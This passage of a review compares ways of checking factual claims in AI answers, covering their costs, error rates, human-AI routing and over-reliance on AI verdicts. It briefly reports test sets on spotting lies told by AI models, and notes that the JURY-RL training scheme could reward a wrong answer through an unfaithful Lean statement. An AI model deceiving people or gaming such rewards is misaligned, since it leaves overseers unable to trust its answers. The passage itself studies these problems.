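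Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed labels that record whether a summary is faithful to its article. They took cases from two collections of these labels, SummEval and QAGS-C, in which the answer from GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the label. When both models' answers differed from the label, the two reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval.

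The design favoured the models, though. The reviewers, who were two of the researchers, saw the models' explanations before deciding and worked from their own definitions of an unsupported statement. When they couldn't agree, they took a vote that counted the original label, their two labels and the two models' verdicts. If both models opposed the original label and the reviewers split, the models' verdict prevailed by three votes to two.

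Huang and colleagues used blind comparisons for part of a similar review, with mixed results. Their checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In 12 of these cases, the abstract supplied with the claim didn't justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for the checker's verdict with the reasons for the label, without knowing which was which. They couldn't decide on seven, and they preferred the checker's reasons in four of the remaining ten. The researchers estimate that the checker was right on 94.7% of the claims, up from 84.6% under the original labels. That estimate counts all 12 unjustified labels in the checker's favour, although a label can be correct even if the supplied abstract doesn't prove it.

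On ExpertQA, a set of expert-labelled sentences from AI answers, the same checker's verdicts differed from the labels much more often, on 90 of 200 sentences. Experts who relabelled 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict reached the same verdict as the checker on 28. They could use search engines and language models, so their verdicts may not be fully independent of the checker's.

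A reviewer who changes reference answers to match what most models chose will often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which most models had disagreed with the reference answer. A GPT-5.4 checker with access to authoritative sources judged about 1,000 of these and found the reference answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Two people checked 50 of its decisions and upheld 46.

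All of these reviews except the one of FOLIO and MALLS began with cases where a model disagreed with a label. Correcting only those labels can raise the model's score but almost never lower it, because nobody re-examines the cases where the model and the label share a mistake. *DeepFact*'s test set has a related problem. The experts' final labels include revisions proposed by versions of its checker, and the published comparison scores those versions against the same labels. The researchers acknowledge that updates could bias the labels toward a checker's judgments, and plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

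### What people alone can settle

The studies' rules would treat the earlier claim, that Australia's 2021 census missed a negligible number of people, in different ways. Wilde and colleagues' experts would mark it true, since no evidence clearly contradicts it, unless their filter for vague claims had already removed it. Huang and colleagues exclude opinions from checking. Under Niwa and colleagues' rules, a claim is labelled as having no truth value only if all three annotators agree that it has none. If two chose that label and the third marked the claim supported, citing the net undercount of 0.7%, the final label would be "supported".

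People also disagree about whether a statement is a factual claim. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two researchers sorted 178 mistaken comments from reviews of scientific papers into factual errors, matters of judgement and unclear cases. They disagreed on 38 comments, and for 17 of those, one chose factual error and the other chose matter of judgement.

Unlike a document or a solver, a judge who knows what the figure is for can decide what "missed" covers, which population matters and how large a shortfall the reader can tolerate. People seem to judge relevance consistently when they can see the question. In Niwa and colleagues' test, all the labels for how directly a claim answered the question matched on 96% of 50 claims. Without a stated purpose, a panel can only vote on how its members would use the word "negligible". If nine out of ten statisticians called 0.7% negligible, that would be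 good evidence of how statisticians use the word, but a health department dividing funds among communities would have no reason to accept their threshold.

Checking a claim also takes human judgment when good sources conflict. One SciFact claim is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. An older study supports it, but newer research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Somebody has to decide whether an increase in this broader category counts against a claim about serious events, and how much weight to give the longer follow-up.

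However, judgement can't replace missing information. Experts can't tell just by thinking about it whether the people who avoided the census form also avoided the follow-up survey. Someone would have to look for those people in other records.

The most useful thing a person can do with the "negligible" claim is replace it with one that the evidence can settle. For example, "The net undercount in Australia's 2021 census was below 1% of the population" specifies a measure and a threshold, so anyone can check it against the Bureau's figure of 0.7%.

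## What each check costs

Every part of a check takes time or money, including the time a person spends rewriting a vague claim so that evidence can settle it. Published figures range from a fraction of a cent to hours of an expert's work per claim. They are hard to compare because some cover only reading the evidence, not searching for it, and because they may be given per claim, article, paper or theorem.

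### Paying people

Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three separate judgements at $2.50 each. Each judgement took about three minutes, or nine minutes per claim. The whole project took 294 hours and cost about $14,600, or roughly $50 an hour, paid to a professional annotation company. A program had already collected the pages, and annotators could stop at the first page that settled the claim. Many claims had no such page, and only 1,179 ended up supported or refuted, so each of those verdicts cost about $12.40.

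People work much faster when they have less to read. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators labelled about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. Each claim was a fragment of a short answer, which a program had split at punctuation and common words. Annotators marked each fragment correct or incorrect, and had a Wikipedia page that should contain the answer. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", for example, they marked only "Clovis" as wrong. At $50 an hour, each label would cost about 14 cents.

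Dentan and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label all 34,145 fragments. This cost about $50, or 0.15 cents per fragment for both labels, while one person would have needed about 100 hours. The team then discarded every answer in which the two models disagreed about any fragment, which removed 39% of the fragments.

Expert checking is slow. Huang and colleagues report that experts spent over 400 hours on 944 claims from AI research reports, an average of at least 25 minutes each, and that a single claim can take hours. The total includes later rounds in which the experts ruled on disputes. Those rulings were faster than the original verdicts, taking about 30% as long per claim in the last round, partly because the experts already knew the reports and the evidence.

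Debate also takes a person's time if the judge is human. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the judge had at most 600 words to read, which takes two or three minutes. A human judge would probably cost far more than the six short model replies.

### Paying for searches and model judges

The cost of an automatic check comes from web searches, page downloads and tokens, the pieces of words by which companies bill for the use of a model. Judging claims against documents already retrieved costs very little. In *DEER* (2025), a model did this for $0.95 per 1,000 claims. It handled 20 claims at a time, saw only the two best-matching passages for each, and was right on 77% of them. Making several calls to a model usually multiplies the cost. *CoVer* (2026) estimates that other checkers cost $0.0030 to $0.0052 per request with one call, and that four of them cost $0.0167 to $0.0235 when run with an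 average of 5.3 calls. The paper's own method also averages 5.3 calls but costs only $0.0059, because it uses less than half as many tokens.

Searching usually costs more than reading. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system that checks claims with images, GPT-5.1 cost 1.3 cents per claim and an image search cost 0.3 cents. Downloading the pages through a paid service could add 5 cents per image, though free software worked about as well. The price of a web search varies a lot between suppliers. *FineVerify* (2026), which tests ways of checking search agents' answers, uses a price of 1 cent per search, while *VEX-Bench* (2026) uses 2.5 cents. At those prices, the 107 searches that SAFE ran per answer in Zheng and colleagues' comparison would cost between $1.07 and $2.67, and EAVer's three searches between 3 and 8 cents.

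In *VEX-Bench*, cheap models wrote a false article for about 0.1 cents, but an agent needed over 20 cents to check one. Checking everything such models write would therefore cost roughly 200 times as much as generating it. Searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average.

Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that their automated checker, SAFE, was more than 20 times cheaper than crowdsourced human annotators, but they tested it on simpler claims than those in research reports. On Huang and colleagues' test set, SAFE cost almost nothing but was right on only 55.9% of claims. Huang and colleagues' own checker was right on 83.4% but cost $1.16 per claim, because it read about 517,000 tokens for each. Checking ten related claims together lowered its cost to $0.21 per claim and its accuracy to 76.3%.

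Spending more on the same method doesn't always improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues let another research agent search more deeply, its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and its accuracy went from 69.1% to 68.3%. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, tools that follow fixed rules cost a fraction of a cent per citation and a single model call costs cents. Agents that look things up cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

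Checking some claims in scientific papers requires rerunning the experiment. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a paper against the literature, its own derivations and, if possible, its code. Model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, which is under 3 cents per claim, given that the papers with a full list of claims had about 120 each. For papers where at least one experiment ran to the end, the total rose to $14.40, of which $10.30 was for computing time. Only 14 of the 28 papers with code got that far, and only eight produced a result that matched the conditions of a claim closely enough to count as evidence.

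### Paying for a proof and for its statement

The price of a formal proof depends on whether it includes finding the proof, checking it, or confirming that the statement is faithful.

Finding proofs has become cheap for problems of moderate difficulty. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that a complete run over 244 theorems cost $1.44 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2.25 with GPT-6 Luna, less than a cent per theorem. The theorems that needed a search took three to five minutes each. All the theorems were already in Lean, so they didn't need translating. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a running cost of about $5 per problem for a system that also translates statements and proofs from research papers.

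The $5 figure is based on a subscription, which can cost far less than the same tokens at list price. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a Lean library that covers 24 economics and computer science papers, 20 of them in full. The logged tokens would have cost about $16,400 at list prices, but the work ran on a $200-a-month plan. A large project budgeted at subscription prices could cost much more if the company changes the plan's limits.

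Checking a finished proof uses no model tokens, and anyone with a computer can repeat it. People do most of the remaining work, which is confirming that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. *EconCSLib* describes this as the expensive part. This work had barely begun by July 2026, when the library already had nearly a million lines of Lean.

Mei and Douglas, who give one of the few figures for people's time, formalised around 1,000 entries of the mathematical reference work in two person-months. At 160 working hours a month, that is about 19 minutes per entry, or $16 even at the $50 an hour that the Japanese annotation company charged. The 19 minutes cover stating, checking and proving an entry, but many entries had not yet passed the checks on their translation, so finishing them would take longer.

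### The figures together

| Task | Source and year | Price or time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators judge a claim | Niwa and colleagues, 2026 | $7.50 and 9 minutes per claim | Reading up to ten pages already collected |
| One person marks a fragment of an answer | Dentan and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 seconds per fragment | One label, with a Wikipedia page supplied |
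| Experts check sentences from research reports | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | At least 25 minutes per claim | First verdicts and three rounds of disputes |
| A model reads retrieved documents | *DEER*, 2025 | $0.001 per claim | Reading only, no search |
| A model makes about five calls | *CoVer*, 2026 | $0.006 to $0.024 per request | Model tokens |
| A model checks a claim with an image | *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, 2026 | $0.016 to $0.066 per claim | Model, one image search, page downloads |
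| An agent checks an article | *VEX-Bench*, 2026 | Over $0.20 per article | Searches and model tokens |
| An agent reads research papers | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim | Estimated cost, for ten claims together or one alone |
| A system reviews a paper | Yue and colleagues, 2026 | $3.20 per paper, or $14.40 with experiments | Model calls, plus computing time in the higher figure |
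| A system looks for Lean proofs | *VERITAS*, 2026 | Under $0.01 per theorem | Proof search, with the statement already in Lean |
| A system translates and proves | *Beyond the Library*, 2026 | About $5 per problem | Running the system, without the experts' review |
| People and models build a Lean library | Mei and Douglas, 2026 | About 19 minutes per entry | People's time only |

### Fixed and repeated costs

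A web search has to be repeated for each new claim, but a company formalises its rulebook once and can then use it for every answer. If the set-up costs F, each check costs c, and the company checks N claims, then the average cost per claim is

F / N + c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that translating a rulebook and having an expert review it costs $2,000, and that translating and testing each answer then costs 1 cent. The average cost per answer is $2.01 for 1,000 answers and 3 cents for 100,000. This method becomes cheaper than a 5-cent web check after 50,000 answers, and cheaper than a $7.50 human check after fewer than 300.

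The repeated cost can be almost zero if the answers are already in a form that a program can read. *VERITYGATE* (2026) uses fixed rules to compare claims with structured data, which takes about 9 microseconds for a typical set of 14 claims. Nearly all the cost of such a check is in writing the rules and keeping the data correct. When answers are in ordinary prose, as with Amazon's checker, models still have to translate each one, so c stays above zero.

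Set-up costs can also recur. When the company changes its refund policy, someone has to revise the formal rules and review them again. Many verdicts from retrieval need similar upkeep, although proved theorems don't.

### When a more expensive check pays

A cheap check can be expensive to use if its mistakes do damage. For each claim, the expected cost is

price + (q × a × H) + ((1 − q) × r × L).

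Here q is the share of incoming claims that are false, a is the false acceptance rate, and H is the harm done by a false claim that gets through. In the last term, r is the false rejection rate and L is the loss when the check holds back a true claim.

Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could decide, q = 21% were false. Suppose a check passes a = 14% of false claims, close to the 15.3% and 16.8% that Yue and colleagues measured when two general-purpose agents, Codex and Claude Code, checked claims in papers. Then 0.21 × 0.14 = 2.94% of all claims are false and pass the check. If each of these does $100 of harm, they add an average of $2.94 to the cost of every claim, far more than most of the automatic checks cost to run.

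Now suppose that a $7.50 human check on every claim would halve the false acceptances and leave the false rejections as they are. It would stop a false claim 1.47% of the time, so it pays only if

0.0147 × H > $7.50, or H > about $510.

Someone who can't put a figure on the harm can instead consider whether stopping one false claim is worth about $510, which is what it costs with the human check. That is too much for a census figure in a pub quiz, but it might be worth paying if a health department is about to use that figure to allocate funds. H also has to include the harm to everyone who relies on the claim. If 1,000 people will read the same answer, the check is worth its cost once the average harm to each is above 51 cents.

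The example assumes that human review halves the number of errors, and Huang and colleagues' hidden test claims allow a rough comparison. After the first round of disputes, the experts were right on 19 of the 39 claims that the model checker got wrong, but wrong on eight that it got right, so the number of errors fell only from 39 to 28. With that smaller reduction, the threshold in the example would be about $900 instead of $510. The experts also took much longer than nine minutes per claim.

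The threshold depends even more on how many claims are false and how many of those the automatic check accepts. The table gives the level of harm above which the $7.50 check is worth its cost, still assuming that it halves false acceptances. The lowest rate in the table is FactReview's, and the highest is EAVer's on its human-labelled test set.

| Share of claims that are false | 6.8% false acceptance | 14% false acceptance | 36% false acceptance |
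|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11,000 | $5,400 | $2,100 |
| 21% | $1,050 | $510 | $200 |
| 50% | $440 | $210 | $83 |

Even false rejections that look harmless can decide which checker is worth paying for. On Huang and colleagues' test set, SAFE and the newer $1.16 checker seem to accept about the same share of unsupported claims, roughly a fifth to a quarter, judging by their published precision and recall. However, SAFE rejects 59% of the supported claims, compared with 12% for the $1.16 checker. If 79% of incoming claims are true, the extra $1.16 prevents a false rejection about 38% of the time. It is worth paying if a false rejection costs more than about $3, which is less than four minutes of work at $50 an hour.

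False rejections can also make an automatic check a waste when nearly all the claims are true. Suppose the check costs 5 cents, accepts 14% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, and that clearing each wrongly rejected claim takes one annotator's judgement at $2.50. When 21% of claims are false, the check is better than no check if a false claim does more than $1.37 of harm. When only 2% are false, the harm has to exceed about $17, and about five sixths of the combined cost of checking and clearing comes from clearing true claims. *HALLMARK* similarly concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile mainly where false entries are common, or where people will review the rejected ones anyway.

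## Combining the checks

Clearing true claims costs less when most of them never reach a person. A checker can arrange this by trying the cheap methods first and passing on only what they leave open. The costs and error rates of the single methods suggest this order:

1. Split the answer into standalone claims and give each one a date.
2. Calculate or prove whatever follows from other figures or rules, and list those premises.
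3. Search for documents that settle the premises and the remaining claims.
4. Send people the claims on which the automatic verdict is uncertain or the sources conflict.
5. Report everything still undecided as unverified.

Calculation comes before search because it costs almost nothing, while a search costs a cent or more. Calculation also shows which figures to look up. If an answer gives two counts and a percentage that don't fit together, at least one of the three is wrong, and the checker can detect this before it opens a page. Human review comes after the search because people's time is expensive and they can start from the documents the search found.

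### The three census claims

The claim that Australia's 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people involves no calculation, so it goes straight to search. If the judge marks the Bureau's main table as supporting the claim and the page that gives 25,417,999 as refuting it, the claim goes to a person, who only has to read the notes on coverage.

A solver confirms the claim of 8.6% growth if the two counts are right. The earlier search already covered the 2021 count, so only the 2016 count still needs a source. If the search also returns the larger 2016 total, which includes overseas visitors, the solver confirms the claim with one figure and rejects it with the other, so the claim goes to a person. Because the growth claim also depends on the 2021 count, a mistake about that count would affect both claims.

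The claim that the census missed a negligible number of people stays unverified unless the person who asked can say what the figure is for. If they can't, the report to the user might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people | Supported | The Bureau's table, for usual residents including the small territories |
| It counted 8.6% more people than the 2016 census | Supported | Two Bureau counts on the same basis, and arithmetic |
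| It missed a negligible number of people | Not enough information | The claim gives no threshold; the Bureau puts the net undercount at 0.7% |

A person may have to check all three claims here, which would be far too expensive for most answers. The cost of the procedure therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, where the system chooses which automatic verdicts to accept.

### Routing by confidence

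Confidence routing accepts the automatic verdict if its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise sends the claim to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

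The automatic checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select exact quotations and give a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted replies, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the checker's answer, and the share of the remaining replies that gave it became the checker's confidence. With only two possible verdicts, the confidence was always at least 0.5.

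The researchers also recruited 475 people online to rate the sentences without AI help. A single person was right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of about five people 80.6%, and the AI checker 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers gave people the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and kept the AI's verdict on the rest.

Converted into sentences, the published percentages show where the gain came from:

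| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92.3%) | not used |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences it was unsure about, so they had to read only 15% of the set. They judged 200 of those sentences correctly, compared with 169 for the AI. The AI was right on 1,513 of the other sentences, which brings the total to 1,713 for the combination and 1,682 for the AI alone, a gain of about 30. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, the 280 human verdicts would cost $2,100, or about $70 for each extra correct verdict.

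The AI was also wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about, and this kind of routing never sends those to a person. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Agreement between repeated runs can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, as Tan and colleagues found for models answering from memory. A team can at least estimate how many confident verdicts are wrong by having people check a random sample of them. In this test, a sample of 100 would have contained about eight errors.

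Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which, as they acknowledge, tends to inflate it. Two findings suggest that the gain isn't just an effect of this choice. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and routing at 0.62 reached 90.3% when the team later collected new human ratings.

### What people should see

The AI has already searched for evidence on the sentences that people receive, so making people search again from scratch seems wasteful. The team compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of raters for each. Some raters saw only the AI's search results, while others also saw its selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence, in various combinations. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only one kind of help made a statistically significant difference to individual raters' accuracy.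 Showing the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, raised it from 67.3% to 73.3%.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why. The 45% in the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
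| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to adopt the verdict. This helped them on the 60% of sentences where it was right, but on the rest they did much worse than people working alone. This over-reliance does particular damage after routing, because the system sends people the sentences on which the AI is most often wrong. People are useful there because they make different mistakes from the AI, and they lose that advantage when they copy its verdict. Quotations leave the conclusion to the reader, so they may still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

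Neither warnings nor extra pay prevented over-reliance. The instructions told raters that the assistant made mistakes, and the screen labelled its verdict as possibly incorrect. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong.

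The team also showed some raters two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, much like a single-turn debate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. The researchers point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that the raters had a lot of text to read.

When about five people judged each uncertain sentence with the quotations on screen, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict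 and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help.

People can benefit from an AI's verdict under other conditions. The experts in Huang and colleagues' study judged each claim themselves before seeing the model's case against their verdict, and they kept most of the correct verdicts that the model disputed. They also knew the subject and had far more time per claim. No experiment has isolated which of these differences mattered.

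### Why routing often fails

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried routing on a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight test sets. Two sets, with about 39% of the items, were factual, one covering cultural knowledge and the other questions that need a web search. The other sets covered tasks such as spotting lies by AI models, judging whether a robot's plan is safe, and choosing which of two replies a person had preferred. Rishub Jain led both this project and the DeepMind one, so it isn't an independent test of his earlier result.

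Taking the majority of three people as the human answer, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They often failed on different items:

| | Claude Sonnet right | Claude Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either answer was right, and would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Pairing two models would leave less to gain than pairing a model with people. On the items set aside for testing, a perfect choice between Claude Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a perfect choice between either model and people. People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors than the models' errors did with each other.

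Real routers fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a test set, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting that measure, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. Some configurations outperformed the better of the two sources alone and others did worse. On average they scored 0.3 points below it, even though the researchers favoured the routers by using whichever routing rule had scored best on the test items for each configuration.

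A little algebra helps explain why. Let a be the AI's chance of being right on a claim, q₁ people's accuracy when the AI is right, and q₀ their accuracy when it is wrong. People are right with probability

a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀,

so sending them the claim pays only if

a < q₀ / (1 − q₁ + q₀).

In the table above, q₁ is 49.8/65.3 = 76% and q₀ is 12.7/34.7 = 37%, so the limit is about 61%. The AI's average accuracy was only slightly higher. If the rates hold across claims, moving an average claim from one source to the other changes little, and a router helps only by finding the claims on which the AI does much worse than usual. In the DeepMind experiment, the limit calculated from unassisted raters' results on the uncertain sentences is about 68%. The AI's accuracy was well below that on those sentences, at 60.5%, and far above it on the others.

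Shi and colleagues' confidence measures weren't good enough to find such claims reliably. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Adjusting the confidences so that, for example, answers at 80% are right 80% of the time made little difference, because it mostly leaves the claims in the same order.

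The team also tried routing by the content of the question. A language model read each question and sent it to people if it matched certain patterns, such as a factual question that someone could answer with a web search. The rules came from an earlier study and didn't work well on these questions. The router scored 6.9 points below the AI alone on the cultural knowledge set and 4.2 points below it on the search questions, though the second difference could be due to chance. Its scores on both sets were almost the same as people's, so it had probably sent people nearly every question.

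The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether a sentence from an AI answer is accurate | Eight tasks, two of them factual |
| AI | A checker trained for this task, with web search | General models, with web search on the factual sets |
| Confidence | Agreement among about 33 runs | Stated confidence, or agreement among five runs |
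| Cut-off | Chosen on the test sentences | Fitted on separate items, pooled across tasks |
| Effect of routing | 1.6 points above the AI alone | 0.3 points below the better source on average |

A cut-off that suits sentences from one chatbot may not suit eight unrelated tasks, and agreement among 33 runs is a finer measure than agreement among five. Shi and colleagues also excluded tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in a first trial, which left few claims that the AI could safely keep. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. The DeepMind task is closer to fact-checking, but its Gemini answers are more than two years old, and newer answers may contain fewer of the errors that lowered the AI checker's confidence.

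### Assistance that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues found the same over-reliance as the DeepMind team. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. In another, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the others to the person. On items the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the divided tasks. On items it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided tasks.

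Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. A team that looked only at these averages would miss that people corrected far fewer of the model's errors when given candidate answers. In that condition, q₀ fell to 21% and q₁ rose to about 84%. This lowers the limit for useful routing from 61% to about 56%, so fewer claims are worth sending to people.

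The candidate answers reduced people's accuracy most on the search questions, where it dropped by 26.3 points. The assistants in this experiment couldn't search the web, so they offered candidates from memory for questions that need a source. Listing alternatives also didn't reliably help people avoid a wrong top candidate. On the lie-detection set, when the model's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

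In the divided tasks, Gemini usually left people little to do. On the cultural knowledge set, it had already answered 96% of the smaller questions. Most people were therefore reviewing a model's answers, just as they do when they are shown its verdict.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the records don't show that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. Still, the drop on items the model got wrong is large and fits what happened at DeepMind.

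### A cheap model before an expensive one

The stronger check can also be a model. In a cascade, a cheap model judges every claim, and a more expensive model judges only those the cheap one is unsure about. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade on 495 claims from 11 public collections. Each claim came with a document, and the task was to judge whether the document supported the claim, so no search was needed. People had labelled 297 of the claims supported and 198 unsupported.

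The cheap model was Jev, a commercial checker from TypeSafe that returns only a verdict with a probability. The expensive one was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Do Rosario and Atef work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and pays both companies to use their models. They report that neither company had any say in the study, and they have released their predictions and code.

Accuracy here is the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, averaged over the 11 collections.

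| | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.23% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |

The cascade sent 29.9% of the claims to Astra and cost about a third as much as using Astra for all of them. The accuracy figures are too close to rank the three systems, because the margin of error on the difference between the cascade and Astra is about four points either way. The two models made different errors, with Jev right and Astra wrong on 41 claims and the reverse on 34.

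The false acceptance rates differ more clearly. The cascade accepted 5.08 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than Astra did. That difference is statistically significant on its own but narrowly misses significance after correction for the paper's 13 tests (p = .057). If 21% of 1,000 incoming claims were unsupported, the cascade would accept about 11 more of them than Astra and save $6.01. Saving about 56 cents per extra false acceptance is a bad trade for anyone who could be harmed by one.

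False rejections, however, favor Jev. The published counts imply that Astra wrongly rejected 79 of the 297 supported claims (27%), and Jev 54 (18%). With 790 supported claims in every 1,000, Astra would reject about 66 more of them than Jev. Clearing those at $2.50 each would cost $166, far more than the $8.88 difference between the two models' prices. Astra would also stop about 19 more unsupported claims, so on these figures it would be worth choosing over Jev if each false acceptance did more than about $9 of harm.

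Do Rosario and Atef then tested whether Jev's confidence helped choose which claims to pass on. They sent Astra a random 30.9% of the claims instead, which cost $2.81 per 1,000 and scored 73.36%, a result that isn't distinguishable from Astra's own score. Choosing by confidence beat choosing at random at all six budgets they tried, but the margins of 0.65 to 2.51 points were too small to be sure of with 495 claims. The saving therefore comes from sending fewer claims to the expensive model, regardless of which claims are sent. Sending a random 30% would be expected to let through about 20.5% of the unsupported claims, only slightly more than the cascade's 19.2%.

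Jev's confidence separated supported claims from unsupported ones much better than it separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Jev gave a randomly chosen supported claim a higher probability of support than an unsupported one 87% of the time. But its confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only 72% of the time, about the same as for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence in Shi and colleagues' tests. Astra's interface gives no probabilities, so a cascade couldn't run in the opposite order with this pair. If Jev had identified its own errors perfectly, the cascade would have sent Astra only 20.2% of the claims and reached 82.9%.

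The cascade results also show how much the choice of cut-off can inflate a result. Accuracy was 75.82% and the cost was $1.62 when the researchers chose the cut-off on the same claims they scored, compared with the 74.10% and $2.92 above when they chose it on other claims. The 1.72-point difference is about as large as the whole gain from routing in the DeepMind experiment. The two tests differ too much to attribute that gain to the choice of cut-off, but anyone setting up a router should choose the cut-off on one set of claims and test it on another.

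### A model that searches, with people auditing it

OpenAI combines search, a model judge and human review to measure how often its models state falsehoods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model with web access looks for factual errors in answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use. To test this grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

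Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how many of the claims were false, which isn't given in the card. If 21% were false, as among the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could decide, a grader that passed every claim would agree with perfectly accurate people 79% of the time. OpenAI's review of the disagreements is therefore more informative than the percentage. But the review can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed, and OpenAI was reviewing its own tool.

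A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, again describes a grader that uses the web. The evaluation covers three sets of prompts: ones that call for many facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on all three. Its section on factual errors gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people.

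A comparison like this is valid only if the grader catches about the same share of both models' errors. Suppose 10% of each model's claims are false, but the grader catches 80% of the older model's errors and only 60% of the newer one's, which are harder to spot. The measured error rates would be 8% and 6%, and the newer model would seem to make a quarter fewer errors. To rule this out, people would have to check a sample of each new model's answers, including claims the grader had passed.

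### Votes that a proof has to confirm

For mathematics, a vote among model answers can pick a candidate cheaply, and Lean can then decide whether to accept it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use this combination to train models on problems for which they supply no answers. It is a research method for training, not a service that checks claims for users. For each problem:

1. The model attempts the problem several times.
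2. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
3. A separate system translates the problem and the candidate into Lean and looks for a proof.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, only the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward.

Checking one candidate per problem takes much less compute than trying to prove every different answer, but if the most common answer is wrong, Lean never checks a rarer one that is right. The vote alone would reward the model for agreeing with itself, and the researchers cite earlier work in which that made training collapse. When a proof is also required, a common wrong answer earns a reward only if the Lean statement is unfaithful to the original problem.

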